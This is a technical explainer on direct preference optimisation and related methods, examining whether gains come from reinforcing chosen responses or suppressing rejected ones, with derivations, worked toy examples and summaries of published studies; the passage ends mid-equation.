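# Attributing gains from preference tuning to reinforcing chosen responses or suppressing rejected ones

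## How preference tuning raises some answers and lowers others

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses. A human judge or another model marks the better one as the chosen response and the other as the rejected response. Developers apply this stage after a model has learned general language from large text collections, usually to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 open models that used DPO, and adds that most labs have the engineering resources for other methods with higher peak performance.

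A model may score better after preference tuning because of reinforcement (raising the probability of chosen responses), suppression (lowering the probability of rejected ones), or both together. DPO applies both in every update, so the final score cannot show how much each contributed.

### Probabilities of whole responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The products are extremely small, so researchers work with their logarithms, which add:

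$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.30, has a log-probability of about -120. If that log-probability falls by 5, the response becomes roughly 150 times less likely.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others, but doesn't determine which of them gain. The freed probability may go to the chosen response or to an answer that appears in no training pair. Suppressing rejected responses can therefore improve a model without teaching it any particular good answer, but it can also make the model worse.

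### Supervised fine-tuning, pairs and the reference model

Before preference tuning, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which only raises the probability of example responses. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The effect spreads beyond those examples. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M on only the chosen responses of HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues from Anthropic, and tracked the rejected responses on the side. The log-probabilities of both rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Both kinds are dialogue replies in a similar style, so a model that learns the style from one kind also makes the other more likely.

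Preference pairs add the missing contrast. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and people pick the better one. These pairs are on-policy because the responses come from the model being trained. Pairs from any other source are off-policy. Much practice falls in between, with responses sampled once before training starts because this takes less compute than sampling throughout. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), for example, drew five responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The distinction matters for suppression because pushing down a bad answer that the model often gives removes an error it actually makes. An answer that it would almost never give has little probability to lose, although the update still changes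 the parameters.

DPO also needs a frozen reference model to measure change against. This is normally the SFT checkpoint from which training starts. If the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend creating a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model $r(x,y)$ on preferences and then tune the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from the reference. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem:

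$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the total to one. Let $\ell$ stand for the log-probability of a response given the prompt, with a mark to show which model it comes from. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\ell^*(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

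$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c)] \;-\; \beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_r) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_r)]\Big)\Big]$$

The symbols are:

- $x$, $y_c$ and $y_r$: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all such triples in the data.
- $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$: the log-probability of a response under the model in training and under the frozen reference model.
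- $\beta$: a positive constant, often 0.1. Larger values hold the model closer to the reference.
- $\sigma$: the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Each of the two terms that begin with $\beta$ is an implicit reward, $\hat r(y) = \beta\,[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)]$. The difference in square brackets is a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the reference model's. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely than under the reference model and negative if it has made it less likely. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. When training starts from the reference model, both implicit rewards and the margin are initially zero, so the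 loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

### Two terms, one weight

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each training step moves the parameters. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out of the gradient of the margin, leaving $\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_c) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_r)$. Multiplying the two pieces, and reversing the sign because training moves against the gradient, gives the update for one pair:

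$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_c)}_{\text{reinforcement}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_r)}_{\text{suppression}}$$

The reinforcement term is the SFT update on the chosen response multiplied by a weight, and the suppression term is the SFT update on the rejected response multiplied by the same weight, with the sign reversed. (The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside $\sigma$, but the formula in the main text is correct.)

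That weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering of the pair. It is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and below 0.01 at 5. As the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin, the loss curve flattens and both terms shrink together. The weight matters most for suppression, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, which raised $\ell_\theta(y_c)$ and lowered $\ell_\theta(y_r)$ at constant strength. On a summarisation task, the model produced long strings of the word "when", which they attributed to the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods.

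The weight also makes some pairs count far more than others. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up the weight that each of 1,000 pairs received while they trained GPT-2 models. The top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total early on and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data. Ordinary runs are far shorter, but they also saw the weight become concentrated within three passes in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An average over the whole dataset can therefore misdescribe the pairs that influenced training most.

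The two terms share the weight, so they are not independent. A steep fall in the rejected response's probability widens the margin, which shrinks the weight on reinforcement as well. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) altered the loss so that a rejected response counts for less once it is already improbable. The margin then grows more slowly and the shared weight decays more slowly, as they observed in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by about 1.2, whereas standard DPO lowered it by 11.9. The change both weakens suppression and prolongs reinforcement, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Because reducing one term changes the other, it is hard to interpret any ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect.

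The two gradients have equal weight, but their effects can still differ because they usually differ in size and direction. Where both responses open with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly. In models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, Sasaki and Sato found that over 90% of the entries in the difference between the two gradients were close to zero, which they attribute to shared tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO gives every token in a rejected response the same weight, whether or not that token made the response bad. If a mostly correct answer is rejected for one wrong figure, DPO also pushes down on its correct parts.

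### Different changes, the same loss

The loss depends on the two responses only through the difference between their log-ratios, called the margin. If the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both rise or both fall by 10, the margin doesn't change. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability therefore reduces the loss as much as raising the chosen response's by the same amount.

Suppose that the chosen response starts at a log-probability of -120 and the rejected one at -118. After training they stand at -125 and -140. The plain margin, the simple difference in log-probability, has gone from -2 to 15, a rise of 17. Yet the chosen response has become about 150 times less likely. Two other outcomes give the same rise:

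| What happened | Chosen | Rejected | Rise in plain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fell, rejected fell further | -120 to -125 | -118 to -140 | 17 |
| Only the chosen response moved | -120 to -103 | -118 to -118 | 17 |
| Only the rejected response moved | -120 to -120 | -118 to -135 | 17 |

With $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting checkpoint as reference, the DPO margin is 1.7 in all three rows, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.17, and the weight for the next update is 0.15. A training log that records only loss and margin would look the same for all three. The first row is an example of what researchers call likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls while the loss improves. Lambert presents it as a known risk of DPO.

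### Other objectives

The main alternatives to DPO combine the same two signals in other proportions. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount. Its two terms still share a weight, but each is divided by the length of its own response. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared error, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes as regression towards a fixed margin over the reference model, so both pushes stop at the target and reverse beyond it. ORPO combines an ordinary SFT loss with a penalty based on the odds of the two responses, so reinforcement continues after the contrast between the responses has faded. KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived from a psychological model of gains and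 losses, uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, and a developer can set the strength of each side separately. For reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and -1 for an incorrect one, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that the objective splits exactly into a sum over correct responses and a sum over incorrect ones, both on-policy.

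### Why attribution matters

Data collection is the most expensive decision that depends on whether gains come from reinforcing chosen responses or suppressing rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of chosen responses matters much more than that of rejected ones, which would favor spending the budget on better writers or stronger models for the chosen side. According to later work on delta learning, cited by Lambert, the gap between the two responses matters more than which models produced them. If so, it is worth paying for a cheap, weak model to supply rejected responses. The developer needs fresh samples from the model being tuned if a gain comes from suppressing that model's own frequent errors, because it may no longer make the errors in old pairs.

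How to weight the loss also depends on whether the gain comes from reinforcing chosen responses or suppressing rejected ones. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, and suggest giving undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. *GAW-PO* lowers the weight of rejected tokens whose penalty seems to interfere with preferred behaviour. Weakening suppression in this way is sensible if suppression was mostly causing harm, but it may reduce performance if suppression was producing the gain.

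The side effects also differ, since strong reinforcement can narrow the range of answers a model gives, while strong suppression can move probability to responses that nobody chose. In Mouiche and Bahi's standard DPO run on Pythia-410M, the plain margin rose by 14.45, while chosen responses fell by 11.90 and rejected ones by 26.35. Unrelated responses, which the loss did not target, fell by 27.55, more than the rejected ones, and the outputs that were already most likely became more so. This was one small model trained for several passes, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to larger systems. But a developer who attributes a gain to suppression has reason to measure responses outside the training pairs, because neither the loss nor the margin would show such a shift.

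## Which score rose, and what each explanation predicts

The claim that suppression caused a gain can refer to a term in the loss, one side of the training data, or the probabilities that changed during training. Evidence about one of these does not settle the other two.

### Three meanings of "caused the gain"

Whether the score would have risen as much with a weaker suppression term, or without one, is a question about the training method, and answering it takes another training run. The question applies only to methods that have such a term. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call any part of an update that lowers a response's likelihood a "negative gradient", and they sort common methods by whether they have one. DPO and IPO do, as do the reinforcement learning methods PPO and REINFORCE. Fine-tuning on the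 chosen responses doesn't, and neither does best-of-N training, in which a model imitates the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. Gains from these last two methods cannot come from a suppression term, although both methods rely on judgements of which answers are better.

The question about data is whether different rejected responses would have changed the score. Bad responses can help without being suppressed. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 responses that all ended in a wrong answer. The resulting model beat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 31.67% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and fell 5–10% short of a model that imitated correct responses to the same prompts. The wrong responses often contained self-checks and alternative approaches that were worth copying. Training therefore produced a gain purely by reinforcing responses that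 a preference dataset would label as rejected. The chosen response can also affect which parts of the rejected one DPO pushes down, because tokens that both share cancel.

A training log can show which probabilities moved, without another run, but not why they moved. Mouiche and Bahi report two methods that widened the plain margin on Pythia-410M by the same amount, 8.48. Under IPO, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 0.95 and that of unrelated responses fell by 7.82. Under their gated version of DPO, chosen responses rose by 1.17 and unrelated ones fell by 1.42. A rise in the chosen response's probability doesn't prove that training reinforced it, because lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others.

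### One gradient step on four answers

Suppose that a model can give only four answers to a prompt. A has a probability of 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.05. The preference pair marks B as chosen and D as rejected. The model holds a number $z_i$, called a logit, for each answer, and turns the logits into probabilities with $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of $\log p_B$ is $1 - p_B$ for B's own logit and $-p_i$ for each of the others. A reinforcement step of size 1 adds this gradient to the logits. A suppression step subtracts the corresponding gradient for D. In the order A, B, C, D, the changes are

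$$\Delta z_{\text{reinforce}} = (-0.50,\ +0.70,\ -0.15,\ -0.05)$$

$$\Delta z_{\text{suppress}} = (+0.50,\ +0.30,\ +0.15,\ -0.95)$$

Applying both at once gives $(0, +1, 0, -1)$. The resulting probabilities are:

| Update | A | B (chosen) | C | D (rejected) | Log-probability margin, B over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement alone | 0.280 | 0.557 | 0.119 | 0.044 | 2.54 |
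| Suppression alone | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 3.04 |
| Both | 0.337 | 0.550 | 0.101 | 0.012 | 3.79 |

Suppression alone makes the chosen answer, B, less likely. It raises B's logit by 0.30 but A's by 0.50, because each remaining answer's logit rises by its current probability. Zhu and colleagues derived the same proportional pattern for single tokens. A's probability rises by 0.079, more than twice what D loses, and the rest comes from B and C. A second suppression step would raise A to 0.665 and lower B to 0.243, although D had almost no probability left to lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this concentration on the most likely answer in DPO training, where it is known as the squeezing effect.

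The contributions to the margin add exactly because the margin $\log p_B - \log p_D$ equals $z_B - z_D$. The denominator is the same for both answers and cancels. Reinforcement widens the margin by 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75 and suppression by 0.30 + 0.95 = 1.25, for a total of 2.00. Suppression accounts for 62.5% of the gain.

Changes in probability don't add in this way, because the denominator no longer cancels. Reinforcement alone changes B's probability by +0.257 and suppression alone by -0.015, which sum to +0.242, but the joint update gives +0.250. For A, the corresponding changes are -0.220 and +0.079, which sum to -0.141, but the joint change is -0.163. The differences come from an interaction between the two signals. Adding suppression to reinforcement also lowers B's probability, from 0.557 to 0.550. Suppression therefore produced most of the margin here without making the chosen answer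 more likely.

The 62.5% is also less informative than it looks, because in this setting the split depends only on how likely the two answers were at the start, not on their quality. Reinforcement always contributes $1 - p_B + p_D$ to the margin, and suppression contributes $1 + p_B - p_D$. Suppression therefore gets the larger share when the chosen answer is already more likely than the rejected one, and the smaller share when it is less likely.

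How the step affects the quality of answers depends on whether A, which appears in no pair, is correct. If B is the only correct answer, the chance of sampling a correct one rises from 30% to 55.7% with reinforcement and falls to 28.5% with suppression. If A is also correct, the same updates raise the chance from 80% to 83.7% with reinforcement, 86.4% with suppression and 88.7% with both, so suppression is the more useful signal.

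It also matters which answer training suppresses. If A were the rejected answer instead of D, one suppression step would lower A to 0.324 and raise B to 0.433, making B the most likely answer without any reinforcement. Suppressing A frees more probability for the other answers because A starts with far more than D.

### What the four answers leave out

The effects of reinforcement and suppression add exactly only for steps from the same starting point, and a real run takes many small steps. After two steps in the example, reinforcement alone has widened the margin by 1.24 and suppression alone by 2.52, for a total of 3.76, whereas two joint steps widen it by 4.00. DPO's shared weight $\sigma(-m)$, which the example omits, is another reason separate runs diverge.

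A larger simplification is that the example's four logits move independently. A language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update aimed at one response also moves others. In the example, the joint update can never lower the chosen answer's probability, because no other logit rises as much. In real models it can, even when each response is a single token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained OLMo-1B with DPO on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They trace this to the similarity between the model's internal representations of "No" and "Never". Because of it, pushing down one also lowers the other, and the tokens that gain are those whose representations align with the difference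 between the two.

A toy case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how sharing a parameter between answers can reverse the intended result. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets their probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best one. DPO settled at $\theta = 0.40$, with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the average reward fell from 1 to 0.895. With equal numbers of comparisons between each pair of answers, DPO raised the average reward instead, so the outcome depended on how often each pair appeared in the data as well as on the loss.

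*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to practice by training one small neural network on four prompts with four answers each. For some prompts, DPO mainly lowered the probability of the rejected answer and raised that of answers that were in no preference pair. So the four-answer table is reliable for calculating attribution, but it can't predict which answers will gain in a real model.

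### Which scores suppression alone can raise

| Score | What the score depends on | Can suppression alone raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin or accuracy on held-out pairs | The relative probability of two given responses | Yes, even if every good answer becomes less likely |
| Multiple choice scored by likelihood | The order of a fixed list of options | Yes, if a wrong option drops below the right one |
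| Judged or verified quality of generated answers | Whatever the model writes | Only if better answers gain the freed probability |
| Refusal rate | Whatever the model writes to unsafe prompts | Only if refusals gain the freed probability |

### Margins, ranking accuracy and multiple choice

Two different measures are called preference accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin, which is measured relative to the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls from -120 under the reference model to -123 after training, and the rejected response's falls from -118 to -122. The pair is now correct by reward accuracy and wrong by ranking accuracy, and the model is less likely to write either response. Wills, Li and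 colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same point about reward accuracy, which they call contextual preference accuracy, and conclude that it can't by itself establish better generation. *AMaPO* (2025) treats the two measures as equivalent for most DPO-style methods, but that is wrong for DPO whenever the reference model favours one of the responses.

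Ranking accuracy is low in practice. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested four open preference-tuned models on pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The models ranked 40–42% of the pairs correctly, or 53–54% after correcting for length (chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability). Perfectly optimising the training objective would have allowed 93–99% at the median value of $\beta$. When they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially misranked by the point of lowest validation loss.

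Much of this is due to the reference model. If it favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the ranking becomes correct only once the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from its initial 0.69 to about 0.60 when $c = 2$, and to 0.13 when $c = 20$. DPO can therefore greatly reduce the average loss by widening margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. More recent accuracy figures vary with model size. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports 52.2% pairwise accuracy for a version of DPO for ranked lists on Qwen2.5-1.5B, up from 48.6% before tuning, and 68.5% for the same method on Qwen2.5-7B.

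A comparison can also mix the two measures. *AgenticGen* (2026), on a system that generates advertising videos, reports that preference accuracy rose from 50.18% after SFT to 57.41% after DPO, but it scores the SFT model by raw likelihood and the DPO model by implicit reward. The mismatch probably matters little here, because the SFT model would score about the same by implicit reward. That measure compares a model with its starting point, so before DPO every pair ties, which gives 50% if ties count half. If the SFT model had started at 42% by raw likelihood, as some models do, the change of measure alone would have added eight points.

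The two explanations predict different results on held-out pairs. Reinforcement alone tends to raise the probability of both responses, as Hong and colleagues saw with SFT, and Chen and colleagues found no significant rise in ranking accuracy after fine-tuning several models on chosen responses only. Suppression alone widens the margin between the two responses directly. Cho and colleagues plotted the DPO loss for a chosen response with a starting probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1, and the loss was lowest wherever the rejected probability approached zero, almost regardless of the chosen probability. A clear rise in pair accuracy is therefore some evidence that the contrast with rejected responses caused it, but not that the model now writes better answers.

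In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that getting close to the lowest loss a neural network can reach does not guarantee a low ranking error. Their proof uses near-synonyms, which such a network can hardly score differently. A model that gives both the same score therefore has almost the lowest loss available but may still rank the pair wrongly. Wills and colleagues do prove a guarantee when excess loss is measured against the lowest loss any function could achieve. Reward accuracy then falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so guaranteeing accuracy within ten percentage points of the best requires an excess of no more than 0.005.

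Multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood work much like ranking accuracy with more options. The evaluator computes the probability of each listed option and counts the highest as the model's answer. In the four-answer example, where B is correct but A leads, either suppressing A or reinforcing B makes the model right, so a higher score doesn't show which explanation is correct. Suppressing D leaves the model wrong because A still leads. The score can also rise while all the listed options become less likely, so the model may pick the right option even though it would seldom write any of them unprompted.

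### Generated answers and refusals

Scores based on generated answers also depend on how often the model produces each response. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that a form of win rate, which measures how often a model's answers beat a competitor's, is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and how common each response is. Ranking accuracy ignores how common each response is, so a model could rank two responses perfectly without ever generating either.

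Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 answers. The two rose together while the model was close to its starting point. As it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The researchers suspect that widening the margin between chosen and rejected responses too far damages abilities acquired in pretraining.

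Other studies mostly found the link to be weaker still. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with the same IPO loss on a fixed set of pairs or on fresh samples from the model in training. Models trained on the fixed set reached 60–70% reward accuracy on those pairs. Models trained on fresh samples stayed below 50% but wrote better answers at the same distance from the starting model. Among the models trained on fixed pairs, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation. The winning responses in the dataset became less likely in every run, including those that improved most, so a model can write better answers even when the log-probability of chosen responses falls. The trained models had 770 million parameters and a larger model judged their answers, which limits how far the exact figures generalize.

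*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Making the chosen response more likely, or widening the gap between it and the rejected one, did not reliably improve the win probability, and for DPO and IPO very wide gaps after 1,000 steps were associated with worse answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares two variants of the same method, and the one with lower preference accuracy got the highest overall score for its answers. I expect preference accuracy to be a usable guide early in a run and a poor one later, which is roughly how *AMaPO* justifies using it.

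Suppression alone can improve generated answers, at least where a program can verify them. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on its own wrong answers, it solved 94.0% of MATH test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, a standard method that also reinforces correct answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found negative-only training comparable to standard training on reasoning tasks similar to those used in training. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports no noticeable improvement from negative-only training in domains where the model was initially weak, and positive-only training did better there. This fits the four-answer example, where suppression helps only if good answers already have enough probability to gain from it.

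Tajwar and colleagues found a negative gradient most useful when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model. This only seems to contradict the previous point, because they studied suppression alongside reinforcement. When the two are combined, reinforcement can raise the probability of rare good answers while suppression lowers that of common bad ones.

For verified answers, pass@k separates the explanations better than a single accuracy figure. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Both explanations predict that pass@1 will rise. If reinforcement is responsible, pass@k at large $k$ should stall or fall, because the model concentrates on a few answers. Suppressing frequent errors should not cause that loss. Zhu and colleagues observed this difference in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the positive-only model fell below the untrained model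 once $k$ exceeded 8, while the negative-only model still matched or beat the untrained model at $k = 256$.

How suppression affects refusal rate, the share of unsafe prompts that a model declines, depends on the rejected responses. If they comply with the request, suppression alone can plausibly raise the rate, since many of the remaining likely answers are refusals. If the rejected response is a less preferred refusal, suppression takes probability away from refusing. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a safety test, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an SFT term to reinforce the chosen refusals.

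## What log-probabilities recorded during training show

Recording log-probabilities during the training run that produced a gain is the least compute-intensive way to gather evidence about it. At each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, an evaluator passes a fixed set of responses through the model and records their log-probabilities. This takes little compute compared with a second training run. The evaluator can use the resulting curves to rule out some explanations of a higher score, but not to determine how much of the gain came from reinforcement and how much from suppression, because both affect every curve.

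### What to record

The fixed set should include chosen and rejected responses to both training and held-out prompts, because a model can memorise its training pairs. For each response, the evaluator records the total log-probability, which measures how likely the model is to write it, and the average per token, which can be compared between long and short responses. The starting model's values are the baseline. The figures for individual pairs are worth keeping, because an average can stay flat while half of the pairs rise and half fall.

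Paraphrases of the training responses make good controls. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and of paraphrases that never appeared in training, recording them every 25 updates during SFT. During DPO all of these responses became less likely, but the chosen ones fell more slowly than their paraphrases, and the rejected ones fell faster than theirs. The comparison suggests that reinforcement slowed the decline of the chosen responses, although their log-probabilities alone would suggest that it had no effect.

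Sampling new responses at each checkpoint shows what the model now writes, and scoring them under both that checkpoint and the starting model shows which kinds of answer have become more likely. On average, the responses will be at least as likely under the checkpoint that wrote them as under the starting model. This is because the average difference in log-probability equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which can't be negative. A rise in the log-probability of new responses therefore doesn't show that they are better, and someone still has to judge their quality.

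### Why chosen responses become less likely

Several groups reported in 2024 that chosen responses often lose probability during DPO, a pattern Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement. The loss is an average over the whole dataset, so some chosen responses can still gain probability.

**Coupled gradients.** Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens in a single training step. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. DPO moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$, so for a small step the log-probabilities change by about

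$$\Delta \ell(y_c) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta \ell(y_r) \approx C\,\big(g_c\cdot g_r - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and DPO's shared weight. The squared length $\lVert g\rVert^2$ measures how strongly a signal moves its own response. The dot product $g_c\cdot g_r$ measures how strongly it moves the other response in the same direction, and it is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

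Suppose that $g_c$ has length 2, $g_r$ has length 3, their dot product is 4.8, and $C = 1$. Reinforcement raises the chosen log-probability by 4 and suppression lowers it by 4.8, so it falls by 0.8. The rejected log-probability falls by 4.2, and the margin widens by 3.4. With a dot product of 3, the chosen log-probability would have risen by 1. The chosen response loses probability whenever the dot product exceeds $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. If the dot product exceeds $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$, both responses become more likely, which is a problem when the aim is to stop a model from giving unsafe answers. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often longer than the chosen one, which makes it more likely that both log-probabilities fall. Both tended to fall when the team trained Mistral 7B with DPO on a summarisation dataset.

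The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses become more alike when the responses share words. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The push on a word's logit is one minus its probability, so reinforcement pushes "sentiment" up by 0.1 and suppression pushes it down by 0.2. Because the contexts are so similar, each push largely carries over to the other context, and "sentiment" becomes less likely in both. Words before the point where the responses differ are unaffected because their contributions cancel.

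Yuan and colleagues proved this pattern for responses that differ in one word, assuming that the shared words are more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. They then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gained probability when it was only a single-token label. It lost probability when both responses continued with "sentiment", and lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". A chosen response can therefore become less likely even when the word that makes it correct becomes more likely, so it helps to log the differing tokens separately.

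**Similar internal representations.** The single-token result depends on the theory's simplifying assumption that only the model's last layer learns. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, with a stored vector for that token. Training normally changes the hidden embedding too. When the embedding moves away from the vector for "Never", it also moves away from the similar vector for "No". This is how the chosen token, "No", lost probability in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

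For longer responses they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

This score is Yuan and colleagues' expression for the chosen response, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen response's probability, and calculating the score takes only one pass through the data before training. Razin and colleagues tested it by training models of up to 8 billion parameters on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The higher a set's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one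 response into the other, did not predict the falls, so shared wording is a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement in a real dataset, even though it explains displacement in the controlled examples.

**The reference model.** Some of the decline follows from how developers choose the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = -\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

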